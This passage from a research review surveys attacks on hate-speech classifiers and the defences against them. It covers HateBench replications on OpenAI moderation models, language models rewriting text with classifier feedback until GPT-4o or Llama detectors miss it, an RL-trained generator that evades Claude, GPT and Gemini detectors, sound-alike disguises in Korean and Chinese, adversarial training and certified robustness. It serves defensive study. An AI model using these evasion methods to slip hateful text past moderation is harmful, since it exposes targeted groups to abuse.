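Becker and colleagues first reran the attacks on the original 120 texts. For Perspective and TweetHate, most success rates were within one percentage point of the published ones. The new surrogates agreed with their targets on 92% to 95% of texts, and texts reworded using the surrogates evaded the real classifiers between 20% and 60% of the time.

The team then drew another 120 texts at random from Shen's dataset, and the success rates fell by 0.062 on average. TextFooler's rate on Perspective, for example, fell from 0.966 to 0.883. The attacks still ranked in nearly the same order.

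Becker and colleagues suspect that the way Shen's team selected the original sample made it too easy. A text needed a score of only 0.055 from OpenAI's older model to enter the sample, but any score below 0.37 after rewording counted as an escape. Six of the 120 texts already scored below 0.37 before rewording. Texts from jailbroken models were also underrepresented, at 83% of the sample instead of about 95%.

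The mismatched thresholds can't fully explain the difference. The average of 0.062 matches the detailed results for Perspective and TweetHate, where the selection and the attack used the same thresholds. For OpenAI's newer model, the average difference between the two samples was only about 0.02. The original success rates for OpenAI's service also fit a total of about 114 texts better than 120, which suggests that the software excluded the six unflagged texts from the calculation.

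Some of the difference may be chance. A success rate of 80% measured on 120 texts has a margin of error of about 7 percentage points. The drop was fairly consistent across attacks, but all of them used the same two sets of texts, so if one set was slightly easier, most of the rates measured on it would have been higher. The original figures were probably a few points too high, though nobody has established exactly why.

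### OpenAI's newer model

OpenAI has replaced the model that Shen's team attacked. The new model, omni-moderation, is based on GPT-4o, according to OpenAI's *Upgrading the Moderation API with our new multimodal moderation model* (2024). On the original 120 texts, the attacks' success rates differed from those against the older model by about 0.05 on average. Five of the six attacks became less successful, while the success rate of unconstrained TextFooler rose from 0.974 to 0.991. It needed 310 queries per text instead of 222, and only 7 of the 10 reworded texts that Becker's team checked were still hateful towards the same group.

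The success rate of the constrained version of TextFooler, which has to preserve the target, fell from 0.955 to 0.825, by far the largest change. The newer model is therefore clearly harder to evade with this version, but no harder with the unconstrained one. It is still easy to evade overall. Even DeepWordBug, the weakest program, succeeded on 71% of the original texts and 67% of the new sample. Of the 10 reworded texts checked, 8 were still equally hateful, though with so few checks the true share could be anywhere from about 44% to 97%.

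The choice of threshold also affects the comparison. Becker's team counted scores below 0.37 as escapes for omni-moderation, as Shen's team had for the older model, but a score of 0.37 may not mean the same thing on both. The rewording programs also stop as soon as they reach the threshold they are given, so an operator who used a slightly lower one might catch many of their texts. But a lower threshold can also flag more harmless text. At the thresholds that Becker and colleagues calculated for their separate accuracy tests, most of the classifiers flagged many harmless statements about gay people.

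Becker's team also attacked 120 texts from its newly generated dataset. DeepWordBug succeeded on 76% of them against omni-moderation and constrained TextFooler on 88%, so the weakness is not limited to Shen's texts. But another language model, GPT-5-mini, had labelled this dataset, and in a check of 900 texts, human labellers judged that about a fifth of those it had labelled hateful were acceptable. Some of the texts the programs altered may therefore have been harmless from the start, although all three classifiers had flagged them.

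The team ran all these tests on a fixed version of omni-moderation dated 26 September 2024. OpenAI lets developers choose a dated version instead of requesting the latest one, so other researchers can repeat the attacks on the same model. OpenAI's *Omni-moderation-2024-09-26 Information for developers* (2026) still presented this version as the company's moderation model in June 2026. But the version predates the publication of HateBench, so its better results are weak evidence that OpenAI fixed anything after Shen's team reported the attacks.

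### Language models as detectors

Omni-moderation is a purpose-built scoring model. In *From Insight to Exploit*, Sultana, Rashid and colleagues (2025) instead tested two general language models, GPT-4o and Llama-3-70B, as detectors on tweets from Davidson's dataset. Typos, synonyms and paraphrases made without feedback evaded GPT-4o on none of the tweets and Llama on about 1%.

The team then had language models rewrite each tweet and told them after every attempt whether it had evaded the classifier. Within eight rounds of feedback, this succeeded on 92% to 97% of the tweets with GPT-4o and 90% to 99% with Llama, depending on how much guidance the rewriting model received. The method needs only the classifier's decision, so hiding the scores would not stop it. With GPT-4o, it cost 1.5 to 7 cents per text.

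These rates have the same problem as the first numbers in the HateBench table, but the researchers did not correct them with a hand check. A language model judged whether each rewrite was close enough to the original. When the researchers read some of the rewrites, they found them less aggressive than the originals. The tweets were labelled as hateful or offensive, so the rewriting model could sometimes succeed just by removing the swearing.

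The transfer test doesn't resolve this. Every successful rewrite also got past the classifier that Davidson's team published in 2017. This could mean that the rewrites disguised hate speech very well, or that many of them no longer contained anything a classifier should catch.

Sultana's team tried three defences. In the test with GPT-4o and the more elaborate rewriting method, a filter for unnatural language missed 96% of the rewritten tweets. A language model asked to spot manipulated text missed 99% of them and wrongly flagged 21% of the unaltered tweets. Paraphrasing each tweet before classifying it restored the correct answer for only 2%, which is unsurprising because language models tend to soften hateful text when paraphrasing it.

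*What the Eyes See, the LLMs Miss* (Yang, Malloy and colleagues, 2026) seems at first to contradict the HateBench results. The researchers altered short harmful texts with DeepWordBug, TextBugger and a version of TextFooler and ran them through thirteen moderation systems. Only about 19% got past omni-moderation, and 8% to 10% got past GPT-4o. Becker's team had recorded success rates of 71% to 99% on omni-moderation for programs with the same names.

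Even the 19% overstates what the rewording achieved. Yang and colleagues counted every text that a system missed, including those it would have missed anyway. Omni-moderation had missed 3% to 22% of the unaltered texts, depending on the type of harm. All three programs had almost the same success rate on each system, which suggests that the team had not tuned the changes to each classifier. If so, the two sets of results are compatible and fit the finding by Sultana's team that current language models can withstand changes made blindly but do much worse when the program can keep trying.

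Changes made without feedback can still work if they exploit something the model does not process. Yang's team showed this with its own method, which relies on how text looks. The method got past nearly every system within three attempts, and most participants in a user study could still recognise the harmful message.

### Hostility phrased as an argument

The attacks described so far try to disguise a hateful sentence while keeping it recognisable. A writer can instead argue for the same conclusion in polite language. *SoftHateBench* (Su, Inkpen and Japkowicz, 2026) calls this soft hate speech. A typical text combines a widely shared value, such as public safety, with a claim that some group threatens it, and leaves readers to conclude that the group should be kept out.

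The researchers describe the reasoning in two steps:

value + claim about the group → premise that the group does harm

premise + general rule that harmful things should be restricted → hostile conclusion

Only the value and the claim appear in the text. To build the benchmark, the team took 4,745 hateful posts from existing datasets and had language models work backwards from each post's conclusion to a suitable value and claim. They then made two vaguer versions of each argument, one that refers to the group indirectly and one that also hides the hostility behind disclaimers and insinuation. The table shows the percentage of texts that the classifiers flagged. The last row gives the share of texts in which human annotators could still infer a hostile view, based on 500 examples of each version.

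| | Original posts | Arguments | Group named indirectly | Hostility veiled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average of 12 models | 77% | 44% | 33% | 21% |
| GPT-5-mini | 92% | 70% | 49% | 50% |
| Three older transformer classifiers | 57% | 17% | 11% | 7% |
| Hostile view clear to annotators | – | 85% | 76% | 64% |

The older classifiers, which depend heavily on hostile vocabulary, caught very few of the arguments. Language models caught more but still missed many. GPT-OSS-20B, which often reasons step by step before answering, caught fewer than a much smaller model that does not.

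The decline was partly because the hostility had become unclear to people too. In the vaguest version, annotators could find a hostile view in only 64% of the texts, so a perfect classifier should not flag all of them. But even if every flag was correct, the average model caught only about a third of the clearly hostile texts, and GPT-5-mini caught at most 78%.

The way the team made the texts also lowered the detection rates. The program that generated the arguments discarded any that a safety filter flagged, so texts that were easy to detect were less likely to enter the benchmark. The generated texts still resemble real posts, since annotators shown a mixture of generated texts and real examples from X could tell them apart only 57% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

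Su and colleagues also added the missing premise to the text. With it, Qwen3-4B, a small model, flagged 92% of the vaguest versions, up from 23%. They conclude that the models can recognise hate but fail to work out the unstated steps. This is plausible, but the premise is itself an accusation against the group. Adding it makes the text more openly hostile, so detection should rise even in a model that can't follow an argument.

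The benchmark contains no acceptable texts, so a model that flagged everything would get a perfect score. This matters most for politics and social class, where detection was lowest and hostile arguments most resemble ordinary debate. Without a matching set of legitimate arguments about subjects like immigration, the results cannot show whether the better models recognized the hostility or were just more likely to flag any criticism of a group. A platform's rules may also allow many of these texts. Su and colleagues describe them as policy-compliant, and a classifier that follows the policy would correctly leave them up.

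## Training on evasive examples: paid adversaries in English, generated disguises in Korean and Chinese

When a text gets past a classifier, developers can add it to the training data. The Aalto team did this once for each of its disguises and recovered most of the performance lost to misspellings. On a real platform, evaders would then try something else, so developers have to repeat this adversarial training. In each round, they collect texts that the current model gets wrong, have people label them, and train a new model on the old and new data together.

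If D is the original training data and Eₜ stands for the texts collected in round t, the loop looks like this:

modelₜ₊₁ = train(D + E₁ + E₂ + … + Eₜ)

Almost any model improves on tricks in its training data, so the fair test of modelₜ₊₁ is its error rate on Eₜ₊₁, whose texts were written after it was trained. The loop is worthwhile only if the model also improves on the tricks people try next.

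### Four rounds of paid adversaries

In *Learning from the Worst*, Vidgen, Thrush and colleagues (2020) ran four rounds of this loop in English. They trained their starting model, a version of RoBERTa, on almost 469,000 texts from 11 existing datasets. They then paid 20 annotators to enter texts into a web page that showed whether the model had misclassified each one. The annotators tried to write hateful texts that the model would let through and acceptable texts that it would flag.

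In the first round, the annotators relied on their own ideas. For the second, the team gave them a list of known weaknesses from earlier research, including the attacks by the Aalto team and Hosseini's team. The team thus used published evasion research directly to build a defence. In the third and fourth rounds, the annotators looked for hateful posts on real websites and wrote altered versions of them.

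From the second round on, half of the entries were minimal edits. An annotator changed as little of a text as possible to turn it from hateful to acceptable or vice versa, for instance by aiming a complaint at the local council instead of an ethnic group. Because the two versions share most of their words, a model can only separate them by learning which difference matters.

| Round | Entries | Hateful entries missed | Acceptable entries flagged | All entries misjudged |
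|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 11,157 | 49.2% | 64.6% | 54.7% |
| 2 | 9,996 | 29.7% | 38.9% | 34.3% |
| 3 | 9,950 | 35.1% | 20.5% | 27.8% |
| 4 | 10,152 | 31.7% | 23.7% | 27.7% |

The overall error rate fell by half over the four rounds, which produced 41,255 entries. But after the second round, all of the improvement came from acceptable texts. The share of hateful entries that the model missed rose in round 3 and was still almost a third in round 4. (The paper's text swaps the hateful and acceptable figures for two of the rounds, but the entry counts fit the version above.)

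The annotators were also getting better at fooling the models, so the error rate can stay flat even when the model improves. Vidgen and colleagues separated the two effects by testing every model on texts held back from each round. Around half of these texts came from annotators whose work was not in the training data. The scores below are the average of the F1 for hateful texts and the F1 for acceptable ones, out of 100.

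| Training data | Round 1 texts | Round 2 texts | Round 3 texts | Round 4 texts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Existing datasets | 45 | 54 | 66 | 61 |
| Plus round 1 | 90 | 66 | 63 | 61 |
| Plus rounds 1 and 2 | 91 | 77 | 77 | 75 |
| Plus rounds 1 to 3 | 92 | 78 | 76 | 76 |

Training on the first round's texts doubled the score on texts of that kind but did not improve scores on rounds 3 and 4. The second round's texts improved scores on all later rounds, while the third round's changed scores by about a point in either direction. A model trained only on round 2, with roughly 8,000 texts, did about as well on the last three test sets as one that also had the 469,000 older texts and round 1. The second round's training transferred unusually well, possibly because of the list of known weaknesses or the minimal edits, but the team introduced both at once and did not test them separately.

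The error rate also varied with the kind of hate. Models misjudged 18% of threats, 46% of entries that expressed hostility indirectly, and 55% of entries that praised hateful people, groups or events.

On HateCheck, the set of short test cases on which Perspective got 77% right, accuracy rose from 60% for the starting model to 95% for the last one. This is the team's most impressive result, but two of its members had also helped to write HateCheck, and the list of weaknesses they gave the annotators covers much of the same ground. The team found 21 almost identical sentences in HateCheck and their own data, and warns that the test may not be truly independent. The last model scored 76 on the round 4 texts, which is probably a better guide to how it would cope with people trying to evade it.

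After the first retraining, the model classified 91% of HateCheck's hateful cases correctly but only 67% of the acceptable ones, which was worse than before. Later rounds raised these figures to 95% and 93%. A team that had stopped after one round would have released a classifier that flagged far too much acceptable content.

### What the annotators' work cost

The annotators earned £16 an hour. Half of them worked for twelve weeks and the other half for the last four. They had training sessions, daily meetings and feedback after each round. Other annotators checked the entries, and in the second round three to five of them checked each newly written text that had fooled the model. Two experts settled about 3,700 disputed cases over the whole project.

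Annotators agreed less as the texts became more realistic. Their agreement fell from 0.82 in round 2 to 0.52 in round 4, on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is what chance would produce. The texts a classifier most needs to learn from are also the hardest for people to label, and extra money doesn't entirely solve that problem.

The job also required people to read hateful forums and write hate speech. More than half of the annotators had been targets of online abuse. Vidgen and colleagues followed published guidance on protecting annotators, and kept the group small partly so that they could look after everyone. However, a model can learn the writing habits of a small group instead of the features of hate speech. When the team tested a model on texts by annotators whose work was not in its training data, its performance dropped substantially. Some annotators had also found a sentence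 pattern that the model misclassified and kept reusing it with a different target group each time, until the team banned the practice.

### Disguises people write and disguises programs write

A program can produce thousands of disguised texts without anyone having to write them. This is useful for training only if the disguises resemble what people post. *Perturbations in the Wild*, the study whose misspellings lowered Perspective's precision, also contains the best evidence on this question. To collect real disguises, Le and colleagues took about 18 million texts, many of them from collections of abusive comments, and grouped words that sound alike. They used an extended version of Soundex, an old code for indexing surnames under which "Smith" and "Smyth" both become S530. For a word w, the program returns

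variants(w) = all words v with code(v) = code(w) and edits(v, w) ≤ d

where edits(v, w) is the number of single-letter changes that turn one word into the other, and d is a limit the researchers choose. The program found over 600,000 variants.

The team then checked how many disguised words from other programs appear in real comments. DeepWordBug, one of the programs in the HateBench experiments, produced 31 disguises of five common insults, none of which had been used by 50 or more people on Reddit. Only 0.27% of its disguises of a longer word list appeared in 34 million news comments. For TextBugger, which imitates human typing errors, the figures were 52% and 7%. Much of what a classifier learned from such output would be spellings that almost nobody uses, though these could become more common if abusers started using the programs themselves.

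Training on real disguises worked reasonably well against other real disguises but helped much less against other kinds. Before retraining, an attack that used the mined spellings got past a BERT classifier 71% to 82% of the time, depending on the dataset. After the team retrained the classifier on spellings from a separate collection of news comments, the rate fell to between 30% and 41%. When the attacker could also use TextBugger's spellings, retraining lowered the success rate only from 82% to 72% on one dataset and from 88% to 67% on another.

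Ye, Le and Lee (2023), in *NoisyHate*, found a similar gap in a commercial system. They inserted one spelling mined from ordinary users' writing into each of about 2,100 toxic comments, asked crowd workers which results looked like something a person would write, and kept 1,339. At a threshold of 0.5, Perspective caught 81% of the clean versions and 67% of the disguised ones. The team also rescored four altered sentences from older papers. Their scores had risen from between 0.07 and 0.27 in those papers to between 0.55 and 0.88 in 2022. Perspective had improved on these published attacks but still missed many of the users' spellings. However, four sentences is a very small sample, and the benchmark is partly artificial because a program chose where to put each spelling.

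People are also good at choosing which word to disguise. In *Analyzing the Real Vulnerability of Hate Speech Detection Systems*, Aggarwal and Zesch (2022) asked three people to mark the words they would change in 100 hateful tweets to avoid detection. Disguising a single word chosen this way lowered the F1 on hateful tweets by an average of 13% across twelve kinds of disguise and twelve classifiers. Using a model's internals to choose the word lowered it by the same amount, while choosing at random lowered it by only 3%. An abuser therefore gains little from inside access in picking the word. Aggarwal and Zesch say that developers can fairly easily block any disguise they know about, so the real problem is unseen ones.

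### Korean syllables

Most research on disguised spelling concerns English, where a writer can change, add, remove or separate letters. Other scripts offer more possibilities. Korean writers combine letters into square blocks, one per syllable. Each block has one of 19 initial consonants, one of 21 vowels and sometimes one of 27 final consonants, which makes 11,172 possible blocks. Changing one part of a block often produces a syllable that sounds almost the same to a Korean reader. A computer normally stores the new block as a different character with no visible connection to the old one.

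Lee, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Obfuscation Rules for Detecting and Detoxifying Korean Toxicity*, turned such changes into rules. Korean-language experts studied disguised posts on travel and map sites and sorted the disguises into five classes, based on sound, appearance, other scripts, word structure and added symbols. The team then checked 7,555 existing pairs of toxic and neutral sentences by hand and kept 2,294. A program made three disguised copies of each pair, mixing two, three or four classes of disguise. The resulting dataset, KOTOX, has about 6,900 items, each containing the toxic and the neutral sentence in both plain and disguised form.

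The team trained three existing classifiers on either the plain sentences or the disguised ones, then tested each on both. The table shows F1 scores out of 100.

| Classifier | Trained on plain text: plain test | Trained on plain text: disguised test | Trained on disguised text: plain test | Trained on disguised text: disguised test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HateBERT | 77 | 66 | 77 | 72 |
| RoBERTa | 92 | 70 | 92 | 85 |
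| XLM-R (multilingual) | 95 | 54 | 96 | 90 |

XLM-R gained the most. Training it on plain Korean had made it slightly worse at classifying disguised text than it was before any Korean training. Training it on disguises raised its score on disguised text by 36 points without lowering its score on plain text. The neutral sentences probably helped. The program disguised them too, so a classifier could not simply learn that odd spelling means abuse.

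Lee and colleagues do not report false positives separately, but the F1 score limits how many there can be. Because the dataset has as many neutral sentences as toxic ones, an F1 of 96 on plain text means a false positive rate of at most about 8%, even if XLM-R caught every toxic sentence. On disguised text, an F1 of 90 would allow up to about 23%, so XLM-R might still wrongly flag harmless people who write playfully.

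The same rules produced the training and the test disguises, so the score of 90 is little evidence of how the models would handle a disguise that the rules do not cover. The team did not test whether training on four classes of disguise would help with the fifth. It did test models on a harder task, restoring the original wording of 144 real disguised reviews from travel and map sites. The chrF score, out of 100, measures how many short letter sequences the restored text shares with the original. Fine-tuning on KOTOX raised the scores of three open models from between 6 and 16 to between 22 and 31, compared with 34 to 40 on KOTOX's own test sentences. Some of what the models learned therefore carried over to real writing, but the rules had come from the same kinds of site, and the task did not test toxicity detection.

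Three native speakers had little trouble restoring 500 of the synthetic sentences, averaging a score of 82, so the disguises were far less effective against human readers than against the models.

### Chinese sound-alikes and the model that flagged too much

A Chinese character stands for a syllable with a meaning, and many characters share a pronunciation or differ only in tone. A writer can replace a character with one that sounds similar, so that the sentence looks like nonsense or a harmless, unrelated remark until someone reads it aloud. Characters also consist of smaller components that a writer can separate or swap, and most have a simplified and a traditional form. *ToxiCloakCN* (2024), an earlier collection of disguised Chinese insults, links the popularity of such techniques to keyword censorship. Chinese internet users had already been using them for years, often for reasons unrelated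 to hate.

In *Exploring Multimodal Challenges in Toxic Chinese Detection*, Yang, Cui and colleagues (2025) used a program to disguise about 2,500 toxic sentences in eight ways. They changed less than 30% of the characters on average and removed results that readers found hard to understand. Nine language models then classified each sentence as toxic or not. With instructions in Chinese, GPT-4o-mini's detection rate fell from 86% on the original sentences to an average of 67% on the disguised ones, and DeepSeek-V3's fell from 83% to 60%. Sound-alike characters reduced detection the most, to between 39% and 68%. Switching to traditional characters had little effect, and some models detected more of those sentences than of the originals.

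The team then tried to improve GPT-4o-mini's detection by fine-tuning it on 10, 20 or 40 disguised examples or by putting 10 examples in the prompt. The table shows results for three kinds of disguise and the share of undisguised sentences that the model wrongly called toxic.

| GPT-4o-mini | Disguised toxic sentences caught | Normal sentences flagged |
|---|---|---|
| No examples | 51–73% | 2.7% |
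| 10 examples in the prompt | 87–92% | 4.0% |
| Fine-tuned on 10 examples | 95–99% | 30.6% |
| Fine-tuned on 20 examples | 97–99% | 32.8% |
| Fine-tuned on 40 examples | 97–99% | 31.3% |

After fine-tuning, the model flagged more than 300 in every 1,000 normal sentences, up from 27. Yang and colleagues call this overcorrection. The middle column alone doesn't show it and makes fine-tuning look very successful. One of the wrongly flagged sentences came from someone who admired a friend for running five kilometres a day and joked that their own leg would break.

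Native speakers also checked whether the model had correctly interpreted the texts it flagged. They apparently examined around 30 texts for each type of disguise, and the fine-tuned model had misinterpreted between 43% and 74% of them, depending on the type. Fine-tuning had mostly made the model more likely to flag text. The prompt examples caused far fewer false positives, but the model still misinterpreted 30% to 73% of the disguised texts.

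A likely explanation is that the disguised sentences in this dataset are all toxic, so a model that learns from a handful of them can do well by answering "toxic" more often. KOTOX had thousands of examples and disguised its neutral sentences too, and its classifiers show no sign of a problem this large on plain text. Yang and colleagues acknowledge that their samples were small and that larger ones might work better. The result is good evidence against quick repairs that use only toxic examples, but weaker evidence against adversarial training in general.

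### Real posts from RedNote

Guo, He and colleagues argue in *Lost in Pronunciation* (2025) that computer-made disguises are too predictable, because users often choose a character that sounds only roughly like the original. They collected 500 comments containing sound-alike spellings from RedNote, a Chinese social media platform. Half were offensive, and the other half were mostly wordplay or typing errors, the kind of text an overcorrected classifier would flag.

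None of the tested language models did well. The best, OpenAI's o3-mini, had an F1 of 0.67 and caught 54% of the offensive comments. GPT-4o caught 44% but flagged only 6 of the 250 harmless ones. These models had the opposite weakness to the fine-tuned GPT-4o-mini. They missed much of the disguised abuse but rarely flagged harmless comments.

The real disguises were not clearly harder than artificial ones. o3-mini caught 49% of the sound-alike sentences that Yang and colleagues generated and a slightly higher share of the RedNote comments, while GPT-4o did slightly worse on the comments than on the generated sentences. The comparison is rough because the sentences and instructions differed, but the artificial sentences don't look like a much easier test. However, they include no harmless examples, so they can't distinguish a model that understands disguised text from one that flags any disguised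 text.

Guo and colleagues also improved detection without training by adding a transcription of each comment's pronunciation to the prompt. This raised GPT-4o's recall from 44% to 50% and its false positives from 6 to 9. For Qwen2.5-32B, an open model, recall rose from 52% to 58% and false positives from 37 to 39. Asking the models to reason step by step lowered their recall, because they reasoned about what the characters literally meant. In one example, GPT-4o interpreted a disguised insult as an ordinary description of a building sheltered from the wind.

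### A generator that learns to be indirect

Besides disguising characters, a writer can evade a classifier by avoiding openly hostile statements. *Harder to Defend* (Kang, Lu and colleagues, May 2026) presents CITA, a system that combines both methods to test Chinese classifiers and produce training data for them. A language model first learns from existing datasets to write toxic replies. Reinforcement learning then rewards it for replies that a classifier misses and that a second model judges harmful, indirect and natural. Finally, four small models disguise some of the characters.

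The researchers removed non-toxic texts before counting misses, because only 10% of the model's output was toxic when they rewarded it for evasion alone.

The table shows the percentage of toxic texts that each detector labelled safe. The second column is the average for five existing datasets of Chinese posts.

| Detector | Existing datasets | CITA, stage 1 | After indirectness training | After disguise |
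|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tencent moderation service | 81 | 84 | 90 | 92 |
| Baidu moderation service | 83 | 84 | 90 | 91 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 58 | 71 | 79 | 79 |
| GPT-5.4 | 53 | 56 | 67 | 69 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 48 | 55 | 65 | 68 |
| Qwen3-8B | 32 | 33 | 45 | 47 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 27 | 34 | 42 | 42 |
| Average | 54 | 60 | 68 | 69 |

The exact average after all three stages was 69.48%, but this overstates the attack's effect, because the same detectors missed 54% of posts that nobody had altered for the test (second column). Training the generator to be indirect added about 9 points to the first stage's result, and the disguises added only 1 more. Three annotators also found the disguised texts less natural, and their average rating fell from 4.2 to 3.6 out of 5.

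Much of the miss rate may reflect disagreement about what counts as toxic. In one of the paper's examples, somebody says that a person who keeps criticising others is only showing everyone what pointless comments look like. The comment is rude, but it attacks no group and few platforms would remove it, so a detector that labels it safe has not obviously failed. The figures therefore cover mockery and insinuation in general, and the miss rate for hate speech alone could be quite different.

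Kang and colleagues then used CITA's output for defence, training Qwen3-8B on the generated toxic texts and ordinary acceptable ones. They compared it with the same model trained on a mixture of the five existing datasets. Average accuracy on those datasets' test texts was 92.0% for the CITA-trained model and 90.8% for the other.

The gain came mainly from a cyberbullying dataset, where accuracy rose from 85% to 94%. On the collection of disguised sentences by Yang and colleagues, the CITA-trained model scored 94.5%, against 98.5% for the model trained on the mixture, which had the advantage of including training texts from that collection. The 94.5% was still the CITA-trained model's best result on any of the five datasets. The researchers did not report how well it detects new texts from CITA, which the next round of the loop would measure.

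They did not report false positives either. Each test set had 1,000 toxic and 500 acceptable texts, so an accuracy of 92% means about 120 errors. If all 120 were acceptable texts wrongly flagged as toxic, the false positive rate would be 24%. The actual rate is probably much lower, but the experience with GPT-4o-mini makes it the most useful missing figure.

### The same texts in an evader's hands

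Training a classifier on evasions requires collecting examples, and evaders can use a published collection too. The English dataset contains about 8,400 hateful entries that the model at the time missed. Vidgen and colleagues considered whether someone might study their data and models to learn what gets past moderation. They thought it unlikely, partly because earlier research had already established the weaknesses they reported. That is true of the general techniques, but the dataset also supplies thousands of worked examples.

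Yang and colleagues published their pairs of plain and disguised Chinese sentences to help people build better detectors. A year later, Kang's team used those pairs to train the four models that disguise CITA's output. The team did this to test detectors, but an abuser could have trained such models too.

Kang and colleagues also measured how much the pairs would help an attacker, by comparing their trained models with an untrained one that had only received instructions. Across three detectors, the average miss rate was 61% for text disguised by the trained models, 45% for text disguised by the untrained one, and 59% for the same text with no disguise. The published data therefore made the models much better at disguising text, but in this case an evader would have done almost as well by leaving the text unchanged.

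When researchers collect disguised spellings from real users, the people who invented those spellings already know them. Putting 600,000 of them in one searchable place would still help a newcomer, and Le and colleagues decided not to publish their full dictionary. *CRYPTEXT* (2023), a later project by some of the same researchers, is a tool for looking up such spellings. According to Ye and colleagues, it can show how their use changes over time, which would help a moderator, and it can also disguise a sentence that a visitor types in.

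Developers benefit from a published dataset only if they retrain their classifiers on it. Training on the new data raised the XLM-R classifier's score on disguised Korean from 54 to 90. Large platforms retrain their models regularly, but a small forum that installed a free classifier and never updated it gains nothing from the dataset, and its abusive users can download the examples.

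## Defences meant to hold against changes not seen in training

A classifier can learn only from disguises that somebody has collected or generated, and there are too many to cover them all. Zeng, Xu and colleagues (2023), in *Certified Robustness to Text Adversarial Attacks by Randomized [MASK]*, note that an attack program may have up to 50 substitutes for a single word. With 50 substitutes for every word, a 20-word post offers 1,000 ways to change one word, 475,000 ways to change two and over 140 million ways to change three. An evader needs only one version that works, and misspellings, moved spaces and added words provide many more to try.

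Adversarial training helps with some disguises outside the training data, but not reliably. *CERT-ED* (Huang, Marchant and colleagues, 2024) cites two earlier studies in which adversarial training protected well against the attack the developers had in mind and less well against others. Some researchers have therefore tried to prove that certain changes cannot fool a classifier, including ones no one has tried yet.

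### What a guarantee covers

A classifier f has certified robustness for a text x if no version x′ with at most r changes can alter its answer:

f(x′) = f(x) for every x′ within r changes of x

The certified radius, r, is the number of changes to a post up to which the classifier's answer is proven to stay the same. The proof has to define what counts as a change. The guarantee holds even against someone who has read the paper and downloaded the model, though they do learn to try more than r changes. The answer itself can still be wrong, and if the classifier misses a hateful post, the same proof guarantees that it will also miss variants within r changes.

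Robin Jia and colleagues obtained such guarantees in 2019 with interval bounds. A neural network represents each word as a row of numbers. For each number, the method takes the lowest and highest value among the word and its permitted synonyms, then calculates the range of possible results at each layer. If the whole range of final scores lies above the threshold, no combination of those synonyms can make the classifier miss the text.

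The ranges become too wide. If a lies between 0 and 1, a − a is always 0, but a calculation that treats each a as a separate range gives anything from −1 to 1. This extra width builds up in a deep network, and Zeng and colleagues report that the method is hard to scale to models as large as BERT.

SAFER, which Mao Ye, Chengyue Gong and Qiang Liu introduced in 2020, uses only the network's outputs. It makes many copies of a text, randomly replaces words with synonyms in each, classifies all the copies and takes a vote. A text and its reworded version produce similar collections of copies, so the vote cannot change much. SAFER works with BERT, but both methods need a list of synonyms in advance. Zeng and colleagues object that evaders do not have to keep to the defender's list, and a misspelling or a newly coined insult is unlikely to be on it.

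### Hiding most of the words

Zeng's own method, RanMASK, needs no list because it hides words instead of replacing them. Suppose a post has h words and each copy shows k of them, chosen at random. The classifier labels every copy, and p is the share it labels hateful. An evader then changes d words in any way.

If all the changed words happen to be hidden in a copy, the classifier receives exactly what it would have received from the original, so its answer stays the same. Only copies that show at least one changed word can switch. There are C(h, k) ways to choose the visible words, and C(h − d, k) of them avoid the changed ones. The chance that a copy shows a changed word is therefore

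Δ = 1 − C(h − d, k)/C(h, k)

In the worst case, all of these copies used to vote "hateful" and now vote "acceptable". The share of hateful votes then falls from p to p − Δ, so the majority survives if

p − Δ > 1/2

For a 20-word post with 4 words visible, there are 4,845 ways to choose the visible words.

| Words changed | Choices that avoid them | Δ | Vote share needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3,876 | 0.200 | above 0.700 |
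| 2 | 3,060 | 0.368 | above 0.868 |
| 3 | 2,380 | 0.509 | above 1.009, which is impossible |

Leaving only 2 words visible would extend the guarantee to five changes, but the classifier would have to recognise the post as hateful from 2 random words in about 95% of the copies. Even with 4 words visible, a slur appears in only a fifth of the copies, so the rest of the post has to contain enough evidence to win the vote.

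Checking all possible copies would take too long, so Zeng's team used a random sample of 1,000 to choose the answer and one of 5,000 to certify it. The certificate holds with 95% confidence, so there is a small chance that the guarantee for a particular text is wrong.

The published results also rest on a less strict condition, p − βΔ > 1/2, where β is the share of hateful votes among copies of the original that show at least one of the words the evader will change. Zeng and colleagues set β roughly equal to p, based on tests with randomly chosen words. In the example above, a vote of only 0.625 would then be enough to withstand one change. But an evader chooses the words that matter most, and copies that show those words are more likely to receive a "hateful" vote, so β could be close to 1. The reported radii are therefore probably somewhat too large.

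### Inserted and deleted words

RanMASK's proof covers only replaced words. Huang and colleagues point out that inserting a single word invalidates it, because the altered text is longer and its masked copies no longer match those of the original. Their method, CERT-ED, deletes words instead of masking them, so a text with an extra word can still produce the same shortened copy as the original when the extra word is among those deleted.

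The calculation is similar. If q is the probability of deleting each word, all r changed words disappear with probability qʳ. For a classifier with two labels, the condition becomes

p − (1 − qʳ) ≥ 1/2

At a deletion rate of 90%, this certificate covers at most six changes, and covering all six requires a vote of about 0.97. *RS-Del* (2023) had already derived the certificate, and Huang and colleagues extended it to classifiers with more than two labels. They also argue that Text-CRS, an earlier attempt to cover insertions and deletions, provides no guarantee under this definition for texts of more than two words.

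### Accuracy on news, reviews and spam

The two teams tested their certificates on news topics, sentiment, spam and unreliable news, not on hate speech. The median radius in the table is the number of changed words that the method can certify for at least half of the texts.

| Method and data | Average words | Accuracy, undefended | Accuracy, defended | Median radius |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CERT-ED, news topics | 38 | 94.8% | 93.3% | 2 |
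| CERT-ED, film reviews | 231 | 93.5% | 88.3% | 2 |
| CERT-ED, spam | 228 | 98.0% | 97.8% | 6 |
| CERT-ED, unreliable news (LUN) | 270 | 99.2% | 98.3% | 6 |
| CERT-ED, unreliable news (SatNews) | 385 | 94.2% | 92.1% | 8 |

With 90% of the words hidden, RanMASK reached a median radius of 5 on news topics, at an accuracy of 91.1%. On single sentences from film reviews, its highest median radius was 2, and accuracy fell from 92.4% at light masking to 83.3%. It fell to 49.6% when 90% of the words were hidden. Zeng and colleagues explain that the sentiment of a sentence often depends on one or two words, which heavy masking nearly always removes, whereas a news article contains many words that reveal its topic.

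Hate speech on social media probably resembles the film sentences more than the news articles, since posts are short and a few words often determine whether a post is hateful. If so, a realistic radius would be one or two words, with a noticeable loss of accuracy. This is a guess based on other kinds of text.

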